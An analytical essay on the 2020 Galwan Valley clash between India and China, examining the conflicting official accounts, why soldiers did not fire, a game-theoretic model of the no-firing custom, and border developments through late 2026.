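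China's own figure of four deaths also deserves some doubt and is best treated as a minimum. It came late, and questioning it inside China is dangerous. Qiu Ziming, a blogger with more than two million followers, pointed out in February 2021 that if soldiers had died while trying to rescue comrades, some of those comrades had probably died too. A court in Nanjing sentenced him to eight months in prison for defaming martyrs. The real number may well be higher, but nobody has published good enough evidence to say by how much.

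### The two official accounts

India set out its version on 20 June 2020 in a statement by its foreign ministry spokesman, Anurag Srivastava, which is available from the Indian Embassy in Berlin (2020). Set against what Zhao and Sun said later that week, it conflicts with the Chinese version at almost every step:

| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where the LAC runs | Indian patrols and construction in the valley stayed on India's side | The whole valley is on China's side |
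| How the face-off began | Chinese troops obstructed Indian patrols from early May | Indian troops crossed the LAC on 6 May, after weeks of building |
| What the commanders agreed on 6 June | Both sides would pull back in step, respect the LAC and leave the ground as it was | India would not patrol or build beyond the river mouth, and each side would put an observation post there |
| Who broke that agreement | China, by trying to build "just across the LAC" | India, by demanding that China remove its post and by crossing again |
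| Who attacked on 15 June | Chinese troops, after India had foiled the building | Indian troops, who demolished Chinese tents and then attacked the men sent to negotiate |

India has the better case on the position of the LAC. Its patrols had used the lower valley for years, and the valley was not on the list of disputed areas before 2020. At the press conference on 17 June, a reporter from an Indian news agency asked Zhao why China was claiming a place widely regarded as settled. He replied that the rights and wrongs were very clear, but gave no history. Two days later he said Chinese troops had patrolled the valley for many years. Srivastava answered that the claim contradicted China's own past position.

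India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, then weakened that case. On 19 June he told a meeting of party leaders that no outsider was inside Indian territory in Ladakh. If no Chinese soldier had entered Indian territory, the post at Patrol Point 14 could hardly have been on Indian soil, and Babu's men might have been the ones who crossed. Hours after Modi spoke, Scroll.in reported, China restated its claim to the entire valley. Modi's office issued a clarification the next day, a few hours before Srivastava's statement, as ThePrint noted. It said he had meant the situation after Indian soldiers had driven the intruders off.

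Public documents cannot settle the argument about 6 June, because the commanders published no joint text. India rejected the Chinese version outright, as The Wire's headline *China's Galwan Estuary Claim a Misrepresentation of Agreement, Says India* indicates. There is reason to side with India on the main point. Chadha found that before each of these meetings, a group of senior officials in New Delhi set the most and the least that the Indian commander could concede. A general working within such limits is unlikely to have given up five kilometres of valley that his troops regularly patrolled. The observation posts are easier to believe, because they would have been an ordinary way to keep two armies apart. A misunderstanding over where they could stand might explain why each side felt cheated a week later.

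The two governments disagree less than they appear to about how the fight started. Both say the quarrel was over something the Chinese had put up, and that Indian soldiers acted against it. India's word "foiled" is vague enough to cover pulling down tents, which China alleges and Indian officers described to reporters. So the Indians probably acted first, by moving against the post. Who first struck a person is unknown. Each government blames the other side, and neither has published proof.

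The edited video that China released in February 2021 does not settle the matter. In one scene, Qi stands with his arms spread in front of a group of Indian soldiers. Others show men wading through the river, a crowd shoving with shields and poles, and torches in the dark. The footage supports what both sides say about the river, the numbers involved and the crude weapons. But the editors chose where each clip begins, and the footage cannot show which side of an unmarked line the men are standing on.

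On 24 November 2026, CRI Hindi, the Hindi-language service of China's state broadcaster, released *गलवान घाटी* (2026), a video billed in its title as the untold story of the clash. Four days earlier it had released *हिमालय की रेखाएँ* (2026), a video about the disputed line. According to the written summary of the earlier video, soldiers patrol to register their presence, with no intention of fighting, and India has never made its version of the LAC public, whereas China published its own in 1959.

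The official Chinese story has not changed since the Galwan video appeared. On 5 December 2026, *印度“抗中神剧”何时安息？*, a commentary from the Chinese military outlet 中国军号, repeated that India had crossed the line first and that four Chinese soldiers had died. The tone is milder than in 2020, and the commentary discusses partnership at length. StratNews Global's *China’s Galwan Reset Masks Enduring Suspicion*, an Indian analysis from June 2026, had already described the same combination of softer language and unchanged assumptions.

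The release of an Indian feature film about the battle prompted the December commentary. Chinese official media had been mocking the film since the previous December, according to Tibetan Review's *China seeks to ridicule, condemn Indian movie* (2025). The Chinese commentators said India's defence ministry made the producers cut every direct reference to China and give the Indian soldiers a fictional enemy.

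## Why did neither side open fire at Galwan?

On 18 June 2020, three days after the clash, Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the opposition Congress party, asked on Twitter, "Why were our soldiers sent UNARMED to martyrdom?" The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, replied that the soldiers did carry arms but, by "long-standing practice" under the border agreements, did not use them in face-offs, according to DNA's *Indian troops on border duty carry arms*.

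In an article for ThePrint, Panag argued that the 1996 agreement was meant for policing the border in normal times and puts no limit on what soldiers carry. He said that if an enemy threatens soldiers' lives or territory, the commander on the spot may use every weapon he has, including artillery. Two other retired generals agreed that the men could have fired. B. S. Jaswal, another former head of Northern Command, said in The Business Standard's *‘No restrictions on using firearms’* that permission to carry a gun on patrol implies permission to use it in an emergency like Galwan. Vinod Bhatia, a former director general of military operations, quoted the army's standing order, which rules out weapons "during normal Faceoffs". Bhatia (2020) wrote that Galwan was not normal, and that in any case every soldier may fire in self-defence.

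Panag is right that the agreements let soldiers carry guns. His exception for soldiers in danger is not in the text of the firing ban, so he infers it from the purpose of the agreement. But India's orders, as Bhatia quotes them, allowed for such an exception. Indian soldiers therefore probably had formal permission to shoot that night, and the agreement alone cannot explain why they held back.

It is still unclear whether the Indian soldiers had guns with them. The Wire carried a Reuters investigation in which Indian officials, two soldiers of the regiment and families of the dead said that the men were unarmed. That September, Ajay Banerjee, a reporter for the Indian newspaper The Tribune, wrote the same about Colonel Santosh Babu's party. Bhatia insists that the patrol was armed. IMR, an Indian defence magazine, describes men fighting with bayonets fixed to their rifles, citing soldiers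 who escorted the bodies home. Most of this is second-hand. Babu's first party may have left its rifles behind while some of the men who came later brought theirs.

A lack of rifles can explain why nobody fired in the first half-hour better than it can explain why nobody fired all night. The fight lasted about six hours, and both sides called up hundreds of reinforcements. The Tribune put the number at more than 900 on each side, well above other estimates. Either army could have brought up guns in that time if it had wanted to use them.

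### Five explanations

Five explanations are worth testing, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Soldiers obeyed the written rule | Shooting stops after 1996, and soldiers keep the other border rules too |
| Habit and standing orders held them back | Soldiers stick to the drill under attack, and their conduct changes when the orders change |
| Both sides feared escalation between nuclear powers | Guns fall silent once both states have nuclear weapons, and on other nuclear borders as well |
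| Commanders kept tight control | Nobody fires without clearance, and nobody starts a large fight without it either |
| Shooting was impractical | Nobody fires while the men are tangled together, but some fire before or after, or into the air |

The evidence fits neither prediction of the written-rule explanation well. Chinese soldiers last shot Indians dead on this border in 1975, 21 years before the firing ban. The soldiers at Galwan also kept the ban on firing but broke the ban on force, so respect for the agreements as such cannot explain their restraint. The governments did not treat the texts as binding in general either. They let the promised troop cuts and exchange of maps lapse, and Gokhale describes how Chinese patrols began throwing stones and attacking with nail-studded clubs in the years before Galwan.

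In the summer of 2020 the orders changed while the treaty stayed the same, which allows a further test of these explanations. According to Banerjee, the Indian army responded to Galwan by allowing its troops in Ladakh to fire in self-defence, and both armies began to arm their forward soldiers. By the end of August, soldiers on both sides had fired a few rounds. This fits the explanations based on habit and orders much better than the one based on the treaty. But trust had also collapsed by then, and both armies had brought up tanks and thousands more men. Any of these changes could have made shooting more likely.

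The drill before Galwan also made shooting slow. Forward troops carried their rifles slung on their backs and the magazines in pouches, according to The Business Standard. To fire, a soldier being attacked with clubs had to unsling his rifle, fit a magazine and load a round. Firing would also have gone against his training. ThePrint's *Galwan lesson for Indian soldiers* suggests that the men held back because their terms of engagement stipulated "no escalation", and urges soldiers in such a position to stop waiting for orders. Bhatia told VICE, in *Why Did Soldiers Use Clubs and Stones, Rather Than Guns*, that earlier shoving and stone-throwing had not ended the peace. Soldiers who had seen several fights end in bruises had little reason at first to expect this one to be worse.

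The comparison with Pakistan is strong evidence against nuclear weapons as the explanation. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, yet in 2020 their troops were firing across their own disputed line almost daily. Happymon Jacob, a professor of disarmament in Delhi, made this comparison in VICE, saying that soldiers on the Chinese border "haven't even used a revolver". Yuan (2022), in *External and Domestic Drivers of Nuclear Trilemma in Southern Asia*, observes that the 2020 clashes barely raised the prospect of nuclear escalation, whereas every major conflict between India and Pakistan since 1998 has done so. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) found that Chinese experts tend to dismiss the danger on the Himalayan border because they think the mountains rule out large troop movements. Carnegie Endowment's *At a Crossroads?* (2020) treats the modest role of nuclear weapons in this rivalry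 as a puzzle in its own right.

Rajesh Basrur, a specialist on South Asian security, takes the opposite view in *China-India* (2020), written for RSIS, a Singapore institute, a week after the clash. He regards nuclear weapons as the strongest incentive for both governments to compromise, and cites the absence of gunfire as a sign of nuclear caution. His claim that nuclear powers avoid large wars with each other is well supported. But that caution has not stopped Indian and Pakistani soldiers from firing at each other, so it cannot by itself explain why neither side fired at Galwan.

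Basrur and Jacob also cite trade as a reason for restraint. By Basrur's figures, trade between India and China grew from $2.2 billion in 2000 to $90 billion in 2018. Trade may have given both countries more to lose from a war in 2020, but it was small during most of the years when the habit of not shooting developed.

Fear of ordinary escalation is better supported by the evidence. On the evening of 31 August 2020, Chinese tanks were climbing towards Rechin La, a pass in Ladakh that Indian troops had just occupied, and the regional commander wanted to stop them with artillery. The army chief, General Manoj Naravane, refused. "We cannot be the first ones to fire," he recalls telling the commander, because China could then escalate and paint India as the aggressor. ThePrint's *August 29-30, 2020* (2026) quotes this passage at length from his unpublished memoir. Naravane does not mention nuclear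 weapons there. He was worried about a bigger conventional fight and who would be blamed for it. The written ban probably mattered at this point, because it made it easy to blame whichever side fired first.

The same evening shows how closely India's leaders could control heavy weapons. Naravane had orders not to open fire "till cleared from the very top". The Caravan's *Naravane's Moment of Truth* (2026) describes him ringing the defence minister, the foreign minister, the national security adviser and the chief of defence staff to ask for instructions. At half past ten, more than two hours after the first alarm, the defence minister told him to do whatever he thought appropriate. Rifle fire was apparently less tightly controlled. Naravane writes that Indian soldiers had fired three rounds the day before, in reply to two from the Chinese, and he does not describe anyone seeking clearance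 for those three.

At Galwan, commanders did not have that sort of control over their men. Asia Times reported that Chinese diplomats blamed the clash at the time on a failure of command in the Bihar Regiment, though they had every reason to blame India. Still, the Reuters account describes Indian soldiers who had reached safety on a ridge and then went back into the fight because they could not find their commanding officer, Babu. He died early, and his men fought on for hours without him and without shooting. Their restraint did not depend on an officer beside them giving the order, which again points to drill and habit.

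The last explanation is practical. Bhatia emphasises that the two sides were in such close contact, on a narrow ridge, that anyone who fired risked hitting his own comrades. According to Reuters, the ledge was barely four metres wide. This must have discouraged shooting during the close fighting. But according to the same account, Chinese soldiers also pelted the Indians with stones, which means the Indians were within shooting range. There were also lulls in the fighting, and a warning shot into the air doesn't require a clear target.

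The 1967 clash at Cho La also began hand to hand, but close contact did not prevent shooting for long. Cho La seems to have been fought in daylight, so the darkness at Galwan may explain some of the difference. The other big difference is that in 1967 the two armies had not yet gone through decades of face-offs without shooting.

Habit and standing orders largely explain why Indian soldiers did not fire. The leaders who set those orders feared a wider fight more than a nuclear one, and the darkness and crowding made shooting even less likely. The Chinese side is harder to judge because the PLA's orders for that night are not public. Chinese soldiers may not have needed guns, since they had little to gain from starting a gunfight while they were winning with clubs. An Indian soldier who overheard the radio calls for help told Reuters that the Chinese "overwhelmed our people by sheer numbers".

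### Why "no guns" is easier to keep than "few guns"

The habit of not shooting began without a treaty, so the two armies must have arrived at the same limit without negotiating it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains how rivals can do this through what he calls tacit bargaining. Each side chooses a limit by guessing what the other expects, knowing that the other is guessing too.

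Schelling tested the idea by giving small groups simple puzzles. In one, two people had to divide $100 without talking. Each wrote down a claim, and both got what they asked for only if the claims added up to $100 or less. Of 40 people, 36 wrote $50. In another, two commanders each had to choose a line on a map where their troops would halt, knowing they would fight if their lines overlapped. Most people on both sides chose the river. The fifteen who didn't drew fourteen different lines, so they had almost no chance of matching anyone.

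The river and the even split are focal points, solutions that rivals can settle on without talking because they stand out to both. A focal point need not be fair. The river may leave one commander with much less land, but he accepts it because he could not expect his rival to guess any other line.

Schelling concluded from this that a tacit limit in war has to differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree gives neither side an obvious place to stop. His main example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which "no gas" avoided. He makes the same point about the Korean War, in which the United States used no atomic weapons. A limit on the size of the bombs would have been much harder to sustain.

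The "no guns" custom on the LAC was clearer than "few guns" would have been. Under "few guns", the two armies would have had to agree on whether warning shots counted, whether pistols were allowed but not rifles, and whether a soldier could fire if three men were beating him. An officer who heard a shot across a dark valley would have had to guess whether it was permitted, and if he guessed wrong he would have shot back. Under "no guns" he does not have to guess. The rule is also hard to relax a little. Schelling says a side defending an arbitrary line can at least ask, "If not here, where?" A side that gives up "no guns" for "one warning shot" cannot easily explain why the limit should not be two.

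At Galwan, the no-firing rule favoured whichever side had more men and better clubs on the spot, which by most Indian accounts was China. Schelling thought that a limit that discriminates against one side may be the only one both can settle on, and India would have struggled to find a fairer rule that was equally simple.

Writing a limit down can still help somewhat. In a later book, excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling discusses the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war. All the European participants in the Second World War had signed it, but Schelling does not think this explains why they refrained from using gas. He thinks the protocol gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose, and the threat of retaliation in kind enforced it. The 1996 firing ban seems to have worked in much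 the same way on the LAC, by giving the two armies a shared wording for their existing habit.

*Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion*, a chapter in a history of American strategic thought, objects that Schelling's model assumes the two sides share a way of reaching agreements. Enemies who misread each other's signals may never settle on a limit that looks obvious to an outsider. The objection is weaker on this border than elsewhere, because Indian and Chinese officers had been meeting and watching each other's patrols for decades. Schelling himself thought his analysis helped identify the likely terms of a tacit agreement, but said it gave no strong sense of how probable an agreement was.

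### How a ban on guns can encourage clubs

Schelling's reasoning may also explain why the violence below the limit got worse. Fists, stones, clubs and clubs with nails in them differ by degree, so once soldiers are hitting each other, there is no obvious place to stop until somebody reaches for a gun. The soldiers used fists and stones at Pangong Tso in 2017, but by June 2020 they were using clubs and perhaps nail-studded rods.

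Strategists call a version of this problem the stability–instability paradox, an idea that dates from the Cold War. If two nuclear powers are both sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can fight a conventional war with less fear that it will turn nuclear, so stability at the nuclear level makes lower levels of conflict less stable. Basrur thinks history calls for a modified version, because hostile nuclear powers also avoid large conventional wars and instead engage in proxy wars, raids and small border battles. *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, lists the rivalries to which analysts most often apply the paradox, including those between India and Pakistan and between NATO and Russia. The list does not include India and China, and Basrur says few people have studied the nuclear side of their rivalry.

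The same logic can apply to a lower limit on violence. On the LAC, the trusted limit was gunfire. A soldier who expects his opponent to shoot has no use for a spiked rod, because he would be shot before he got close enough to swing it. If Chinese soldiers did weld nails to iron rods before the fight, they were counting on the Indians not to fire. The rods, if genuine, are some of the best evidence that soldiers trusted the no-firing rule and also evidence of how they exploited it.

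Colonel Anil Bhat, a former spokesman for India's defence ministry, argues in *Galwan’s Lesson For India* (2026) that the border regime "restricts bullets but not brutality" and so invites China to apply pressure just below the level of gunfire. He thinks India should change the rule and keep the option of limited fire against violent incursions. He points to 1967, when Indian artillery hit back hard and large firefights then largely ceased.

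His diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy. India lost 88 lives in the battles of 1967, more than four times as many as at Galwan, and Chinese soldiers shot four more Indians eight years later. "Limited fire" is also a "few guns" rule, with all the difficulties Schelling described.

The rise in violence on the border had causes other than the ban on guns. Basrur cites a study that counted two incidents there in 2003–05 and sixteen in 2012–14. The custom of not shooting was the same in both periods, so something else must have changed. Trust in that custom may have made it safer to start a brawl, but it gave neither side a reason to do so. The most likely causes of the increase are better roads and more frequent patrols, which brought the two armies together more often.

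Kathryn Boehlefeld argues in *Sticks and Stones*, an article for the US Air Force's Air University, that even a fight with clubs can set off an escalation that nobody intends. Each side may mistake the other's defensive moves for preparations to attack, armies tend to prefer the offensive, and leaders have to make decisions with poor information. She finds all three problems on this border in 2020. None of them brought the two countries anywhere near nuclear war that year, but the troops and tanks that both sides sent to the border after Galwan fit her point about mistaking defensive moves well.

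### When does it pay to keep the rule?

A simple model from game theory makes the conditions for such a limit more precise. Imagine that two armies meet in one face-off after another. Each time, each army either keeps the no-firing rule or breaks it. The model needs five quantities:

- R is what an army gets in a round when both keep the rule.
- T is what it gets when it breaks the rule alone, for instance by shooting its way on to a useful hill.
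- P is what it gets when both break the rule and every face-off is a gunfight.
- d is the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1. An army that is impatient, or that expects no further rounds because it is planning a war, has a low d.
- q is the probability that the other side detects a breach and then punishes it for good, by never keeping the rule again.

An army that breaks the rule once gains T − R in that round. With probability q, it then gets P instead of R in every later round and so loses R − P each time. The next round counts for d, the one after that for d², and so on, and these weights add up to d/(1 − d). Breaking the rule does not pay as long as the gain is no bigger than the expected loss:

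T − R ≤ q · d · (R − P) / (1 − d)

Take some purely illustrative numbers: T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and q = 1. The gain from a breach is 2. The expected loss is 3d/(1 − d), which reaches 2 when d is 0.4. The rule therefore holds if each army gives the next face-off at least 40 per cent of the weight of this one. If breaches are harder to detect, the armies have to care more about the future:

| Probability that a breach is detected and punished (q) | Smallest d at which the rule holds |
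|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 |

Raising the value of shooting first has a similar effect. If shooting first is worth 9 instead of 5, d must be at least 0.67 even when every breach is detected.

Gunfire on a quiet mountain is about as easy to detect as any breach could be, but it can be hard to prove who fired. After shots were fired in September 2020, each government said the other side was responsible, as Ho reported in *China, India accuse each other of firing shots in tense border region*. With only two armies present, a government whose troops held their fire can infer that the other side fired, but it has to trust its own soldiers' reports and may not be able to convince anyone else. q could be much lower for a covert attack with many possible culprits, such as the sabotage of a data centre.

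The model assumes that the threat of punishment is believable, which requires an army to prefer shooting back to holding its fire while the other side shoots. It also leaves out accidents, and endless punishment would be a terrible response to a rifle that went off by mistake. Finally, it shows only that a rule can last once both sides follow it. The same inequality could support a ban on guns, on clubs or on patrols, so we need Schelling's focal points to explain why the armies settled on banning guns.

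The model also leaves out clubs. Suppose a surprise attack with clubs is worth 4 to the attacker, a quiet face-off is worth 3, and the other side never retaliates, with guns or otherwise. The attacker then gains 1 from each attack and loses nothing later. The threat that upholds the no-firing rule therefore gives him no reason to avoid attacking with clubs, however much he cares about the future.

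Finally, the model treats each army as a single player, but at Galwan individual soldiers decided whether to fire. A soldier about to fall from a ledge can't expect the hundreds of future face-offs that his government can, so his d is close to zero and, under the model, he should shoot. An army that wants the rule to hold has to restrain him in some other way, such as by training him for years not to fire and sending him out with an unloaded rifle on his back.

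## Did the no-firing rule survive Galwan?

The firing ban broke down eleven weeks after the Galwan clash, when Indian and Chinese soldiers fired warning shots near Pangong Tso at least three times in late August and early September 2020. This was the first known gunfire between the two armies since 1975. The shots hit nobody. The firing then stopped, and neither government has publicly accused the other of shooting since.

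### New orders and warning shots

Less than a week after Galwan, Indian newspapers reported that the army had changed its orders for the LAC to let commanders on the spot authorise firearms in "extraordinary circumstances". The army did not publish the new orders, so it is hard to say how much changed. By Bhatia's account, the old orders ruled out weapons only in normal face-offs and left soldiers a right of self-defence. The new orders may mainly have reassured officers that they would not get in trouble for firing.

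The editor of a Chinese state newspaper objected that letting Indian commanders break the firing ban would seriously violate the border agreements. He had a point about the 1996 ban, but India stayed in that agreement and still expected China to follow it.

On the night of 29 August, Indian troops began occupying a line of peaks and passes south of Pangong Tso, from which they could look down on a Chinese garrison. Some belonged to a force that India recruits from Tibetan exiles, one of whom died when he stepped on an old landmine. India said it had acted to forestall a Chinese move to change the status quo. China said the Indians had crossed the LAC. Over the next ten days, soldiers fired on both shores of the lake:

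| Date in 2020 | Place | Rounds reported | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August | South of the lake | Two Chinese, three Indian | General Naravane's memoir |
| 7 September | South of the lake | "A few", into the air | Indian army statement |
| About 8 September | North shore | 100 to 200, from both sides | Unnamed Indian officials, in the press |

The two armies blamed each other for the shots of 7 September. China's army said that Indian soldiers had crossed the LAC and fired warning shots at a Chinese patrol that had come to negotiate. It said its own troops then took unspecified "countermeasures". India's army denied firing and said that Chinese soldiers had approached an Indian position and fired into the air when the Indians turned them back. No independent evidence shows who was right. Photographs in the Indian press the next day showed Chinese soldiers near the position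 carrying long-bladed poles as well as rifles. If the photographs are genuine, the soldiers were still preparing for a fight at close quarters.

The counts are rough and come entirely from the Indian side, but they rise from five rounds to a hundred or more in nine days, which fits Schelling's argument about "few guns." The soldiers broke the written rule against firing but still kept to one clear limit, the custom of not shooting people. By all accounts, they fired to warn and did not aim at one another.

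### How the two governments contained the breach

On 10 September the foreign ministers, Jaishankar and Wang Yi, met in Moscow and agreed in a joint statement that their troops should keep talking, "quickly disengage" and keep a proper distance. Both governments would abide by the existing border agreements and speed up work on new confidence-building measures. The statement did not mention the warning shots, so neither minister had to admit a breach or withdraw an accusation, which probably made it easier to go back to the no-firing rule. Eleven days later the senior commanders agreed to stop sending more troops to the front line.

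The shooting stopped months before the armies pulled back. Tanks and infantry faced each other south of the lake through the winter, in places only a few hundred metres apart, but neither side reported another shot.

Separating the troops took much longer. Indian officials distinguish disengagement, pulling apart troops in close contact, from de-escalation, sending home the reinforcements behind them. India wanted disengagement everywhere first. According to Chadha, China initially preferred to de-escalate without disengaging, which would have left its forward troops where they were.

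The two armies had already pulled back from Patrol Point 14 in the Galwan Valley in July 2020. In February 2021 they withdrew from both shores of Pangong Tso, and India gave up the heights it had taken in August 2020. They then withdrew from two places in the Gogra–Hot Springs area, between Galwan and the lake, one in August 2021 and the other in September 2022.

These withdrawals came out of talks at three levels. Ministers and national security advisers set the framework, a joint committee of diplomats and officers worked out the steps, and the commanders carried them out. The commanders had met 21 times by February 2024. Chadha finds that top-level meetings helped advance the negotiations, which fits the order of events in September 2020.

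At Galwan, Pangong Tso and Gogra–Hot Springs, the two sides also set up buffer zones, strips of disputed ground that neither army patrols. Patrols that stay out of these zones cannot meet there, so no face-off can lead to shooting. Hooda thinks this works for small areas that both sides can watch constantly. At Pangong Tso, for example, troops on the south shore can easily see whether anyone has entered the zone on the north shore.

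Indian critics complain that the buffer zones have hurt India more than China, because much of the closed ground is land that Indian soldiers used to patrol. In January 2023 the police chief of Leh district wrote that Indian forces no longer had a presence at 26 of 65 patrol points in eastern Ladakh. The zones reduce the number of face-offs only where the two armies have agreed to stay away, and they do not change the rules for using weapons.

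### Yangtse, December 2022

The eastern sector had no such zones. On 9 December 2022, soldiers fought at Yangtse, a high ridge near Tawang in Arunachal Pradesh. Hooda describes a "physical skirmish" between hundreds of men that left severe injuries on both sides, but Rajnath Singh told parliament that a few soldiers on each side were hurt and that no Indian was killed or seriously injured. He said Chinese troops had tried to cross the LAC and change the status quo. China's army said Indian troops had crossed the line and blocked a routine Chinese patrol. The local commanders met on 11 December.

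Neither government alleged a shot, and their silence is good evidence for the same reason as after Galwan.

Yangtse was in some ways a harder test of the no-firing custom than Galwan. Indian commanders by then had permission to use firearms in extreme cases, soldiers on both sides knew that a brawl could kill twenty men, and relations between the two governments were very poor. The soldiers still fought without guns. But the ban on force had not recovered. Troops had also scuffled at Naku La in Sikkim in January 2021, and citations at an Indian army medal ceremony in 2024 described hand-to-hand fights in 2022 that neither government had announced.

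### The patrolling arrangement of October 2024

After September 2022, the withdrawals in Ladakh stalled over two places, Depsang in the north and Demchok in the south. Chadha writes that China treated them as "legacy issues" from before the 2020 stand-off and wanted to resume normal relations without settling them. India refused to resume normal relations until its patrols could return.

Depsang is too big for a buffer zone. In December 2023 Hooda proposed that in places of that size the two armies agree how far and how often to patrol, so that their patrols would not meet. He also wanted drones, helicopters and fixed cameras to check compliance. On 21 October 2024 India announced an arrangement on patrolling in Depsang and Demchok. Neither government has published the text. According to Indian press accounts, patrols have resumed in both places and the two sides coordinate them in advance,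 which is close to the first part of Hooda's proposal.

Modi and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Russia two days after the announcement. In December Jaishankar told parliament that disengagement had been "achieved in full". But the two armies had not de-escalated, since by Chadha's count they still had more than 100,000 troops deployed between them. Jaishankar also said that the steps taken at some of the other friction points were temporary and that the two sides could revisit them.

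China, at least, has since begun to reduce its reinforcements. India's defence ministry said in its September 2026 annual report that China had significantly reduced its deployment during 2025, according to Pasricha (2026), in *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*. The ministry still counted ten brigade-sized Chinese forces along the LAC, and apparently another ten in training areas. Such a brigade has roughly 5,000 soldiers, so some 50,000 may remain near the line. In late 2023 China had about that many in the western sector alone. The ministry gave no figures for India's own troops but called their deployment "robust".

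### Face-offs in Arunachal Pradesh in 2026

Tensions have meanwhile moved east to Arunachal Pradesh. In July 2026 a regional party there sent a team to Taksing, a remote village near the LAC, and alleged that Indian forces could no longer reach several of their patrol points. The Express Tribune's *India says border peace critical to ties with China* (2026) summarises a report by ThePrint that Indian and Chinese patrols came face to face nearby later that month. The Chinese left, then returned in early August with tents.

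An Indian defence spokesman dismissed the reports as unsubstantiated. China's foreign ministry called the border "generally stable". *Chinese experts dismiss hype of border issue* (Deng, 2026) quoted Chinese academics who blamed the hype on Indian domestic politics. *What Will First India-China Corps Commander Talks in Arunachal Achieve?* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said both armies had patrolled this undemarcated area in the past. Some of the old face-offs that the retired general Sanjay Kulkarni described to Rana also took place at Taksing and nearby Maja.

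ThePrint placed the face-off 2.5 kilometres inside Indian-controlled territory. On India's map, that is just outside the two-kilometre zone covered by the 1996 firing ban. The 2005 procedure for face-offs would still have applied, including to any tents pitched during one.

The two governments were already in talks. Diplomats met in New Delhi on 6 August, according to Global Times' *China, India hold meeting on border affairs* (2026). On 25 August Wang Yi and India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, reached the eight-point consensus that assigned boundary delimitation to an expert group. According to Xinhua, they also agreed to add two meeting points for generals and two military hotlines, in the eastern and middle sectors. Hooda counted six hotlines between the armies in 2023, none in the middle sector.

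Generals first used the new channel in the east on 6 and 7 September, when they met at Wacha on the Indian side and then at Damai on the Chinese side. Rana (2026), in *India, China hold first eastern-sector Corps Commander talks over two days*, traces these talks to an understanding of August 2025. The two governments therefore took a year to arrange a type of meeting that had been held in Ladakh since 2020.

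The talks did not end the face-offs. On 22 October Shatrujeet Kapur, the outgoing head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, told his staff that Indian and Chinese troops had faced off at several places in Arunachal Pradesh and that some face-offs were continuing. India's foreign ministry did not deny it. Its spokesman said the border "gets disturbed from time to time" when Chinese forces leave their established patrolling patterns, and referred operational questions to the defence ministry (Jacob 2026, *India says Chinese deviation from established patrolling patterns disturbs LAC situation*). China replied on 26 October that it had strictly kept to the agreed routines. One of the places Kapur meant was Maja (Deshpande 2026, *India and China Hold the Line*).

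The second round of commanders' talks began on 8 November. India's foreign ministry said the talks aimed to improve border management and prevent escalation (Free Press Journal, *India-China Military Talks Focus On Resolving Outstanding Border Issues, Says MEA*, 2026). Afterwards, a source said that "de-escalation was visible" on the ground (Bhattacharjya, *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions*, 2026). On 26 November, Outlook India's *China Says India Border 'Generally Stable'* (2026) reported that China had repeated its August assessment and its claim to the whole state.

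None of these accounts mentions a shot or an injury, which is encouraging, but incidents on this border are often reported late. The fight at Yangtse became public after three days, and the exchange of 100 or more rounds in September 2020 after about a week. A few warning shots on a forested ridge near Taksing could stay secret for longer, especially while both governments are trying to improve relations.

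The two governments have also published no new rule for face-offs since Galwan. The ministers promised new confidence-building measures in Moscow in 2020, but the eight-point consensus of 2026 contains no rule about firearms or about how patrols should behave when they meet. A working group on border management must first agree on its own terms of reference. The November talks covered "engagement protocols", according to Bishnu J in *India, China wrap up second round of military talks on Arunachal border*, but it was unclear whether the measures would take effect before winter. Soldiers who meet on the LAC therefore still rely on the texts of 1996, 2005 and 2013, and on an unpublished patrolling arrangement for two places in Ladakh.

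### Was the rule repaired, or did force hold it in place?

The record since 2020 allows two readings. The first is that the rule was repairable. Soldiers broke it, their governments reaffirmed it within days, and years of talks then removed many of the situations where soldiers might break it again. The second is that each army now has so many troops and guns near the line that neither dares to start shooting.

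Opinion divides roughly by country, and each of these commentators holds a view that suits their own government. Arun Sahgal, a retired Indian brigadier, told Pasricha that India needs a "strong dissuasive posture" however many troops China has. Deshpande argues that India proved its resolve by deploying forward and being ready to fight at Galwan. Qian Feng, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Deng that the important thing is to keep diplomatic and military channels open.

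The case for the build-up is reasonable in theory. An army gains less by shooting first if armed defenders already hold the hill it wants, and a general gunfight is worse for both sides when each has tanks and artillery close by. In the repeated game between the two armies, this lowers both T, the payoff for shooting first, and P, the payoff when both sides shoot, which makes the rule easier to keep. India's capture of the heights probably also gave China a reason to bargain, since China withdrew from the north shore of Pangong Tso under the same deal in which India left the heights.

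The timing fits this reading less well. The two armies went 45 years without a fatal shooting, and for most of that time they had far fewer soldiers near the line. The warning shots came while both sides were rushing in reinforcements and competing for the same hills, so in the short run the build-up seems to have made firing more likely. The shooting stopped within days of the ministers' meeting, but by then the Indians were also well dug in on the heights, so it is hard to separate the effect of the meeting from the effect of their positions.

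The view that the rule was repaired is also somewhat overstated. The governments restored the ban on guns without restoring much trust, as the clash at Yangtse showed, and they have not restored the ban on force. The repair also depended on luck. Two days before the ministers met, soldiers fired a hundred or more rounds on the north shore. If one of those rounds had killed a soldier, the ministers might not have been able to leave the shooting out of their statement.

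On balance, the old habit and the quick political repair explain the lack of gunfire better than the build-up does. The build-up more plausibly explains why neither army has tried another large advance like that of 2020. But Hooda warns that with large forces close at hand, a local incident could escalate rapidly. Troop reductions would better test the two explanations. If both armies reduce their forces and patrols still meet without gunfire, the build-up probably wasn't what preserved the rule. So far only China has reportedly begun reducing its forces, and Bhattacharjya cites an analyst who still describes a "heavy deployment" of Indian troops in Arunachal Pradesh, where the latest face-offs took place.

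## Which targets have nuclear-armed rivals agreed to spare?

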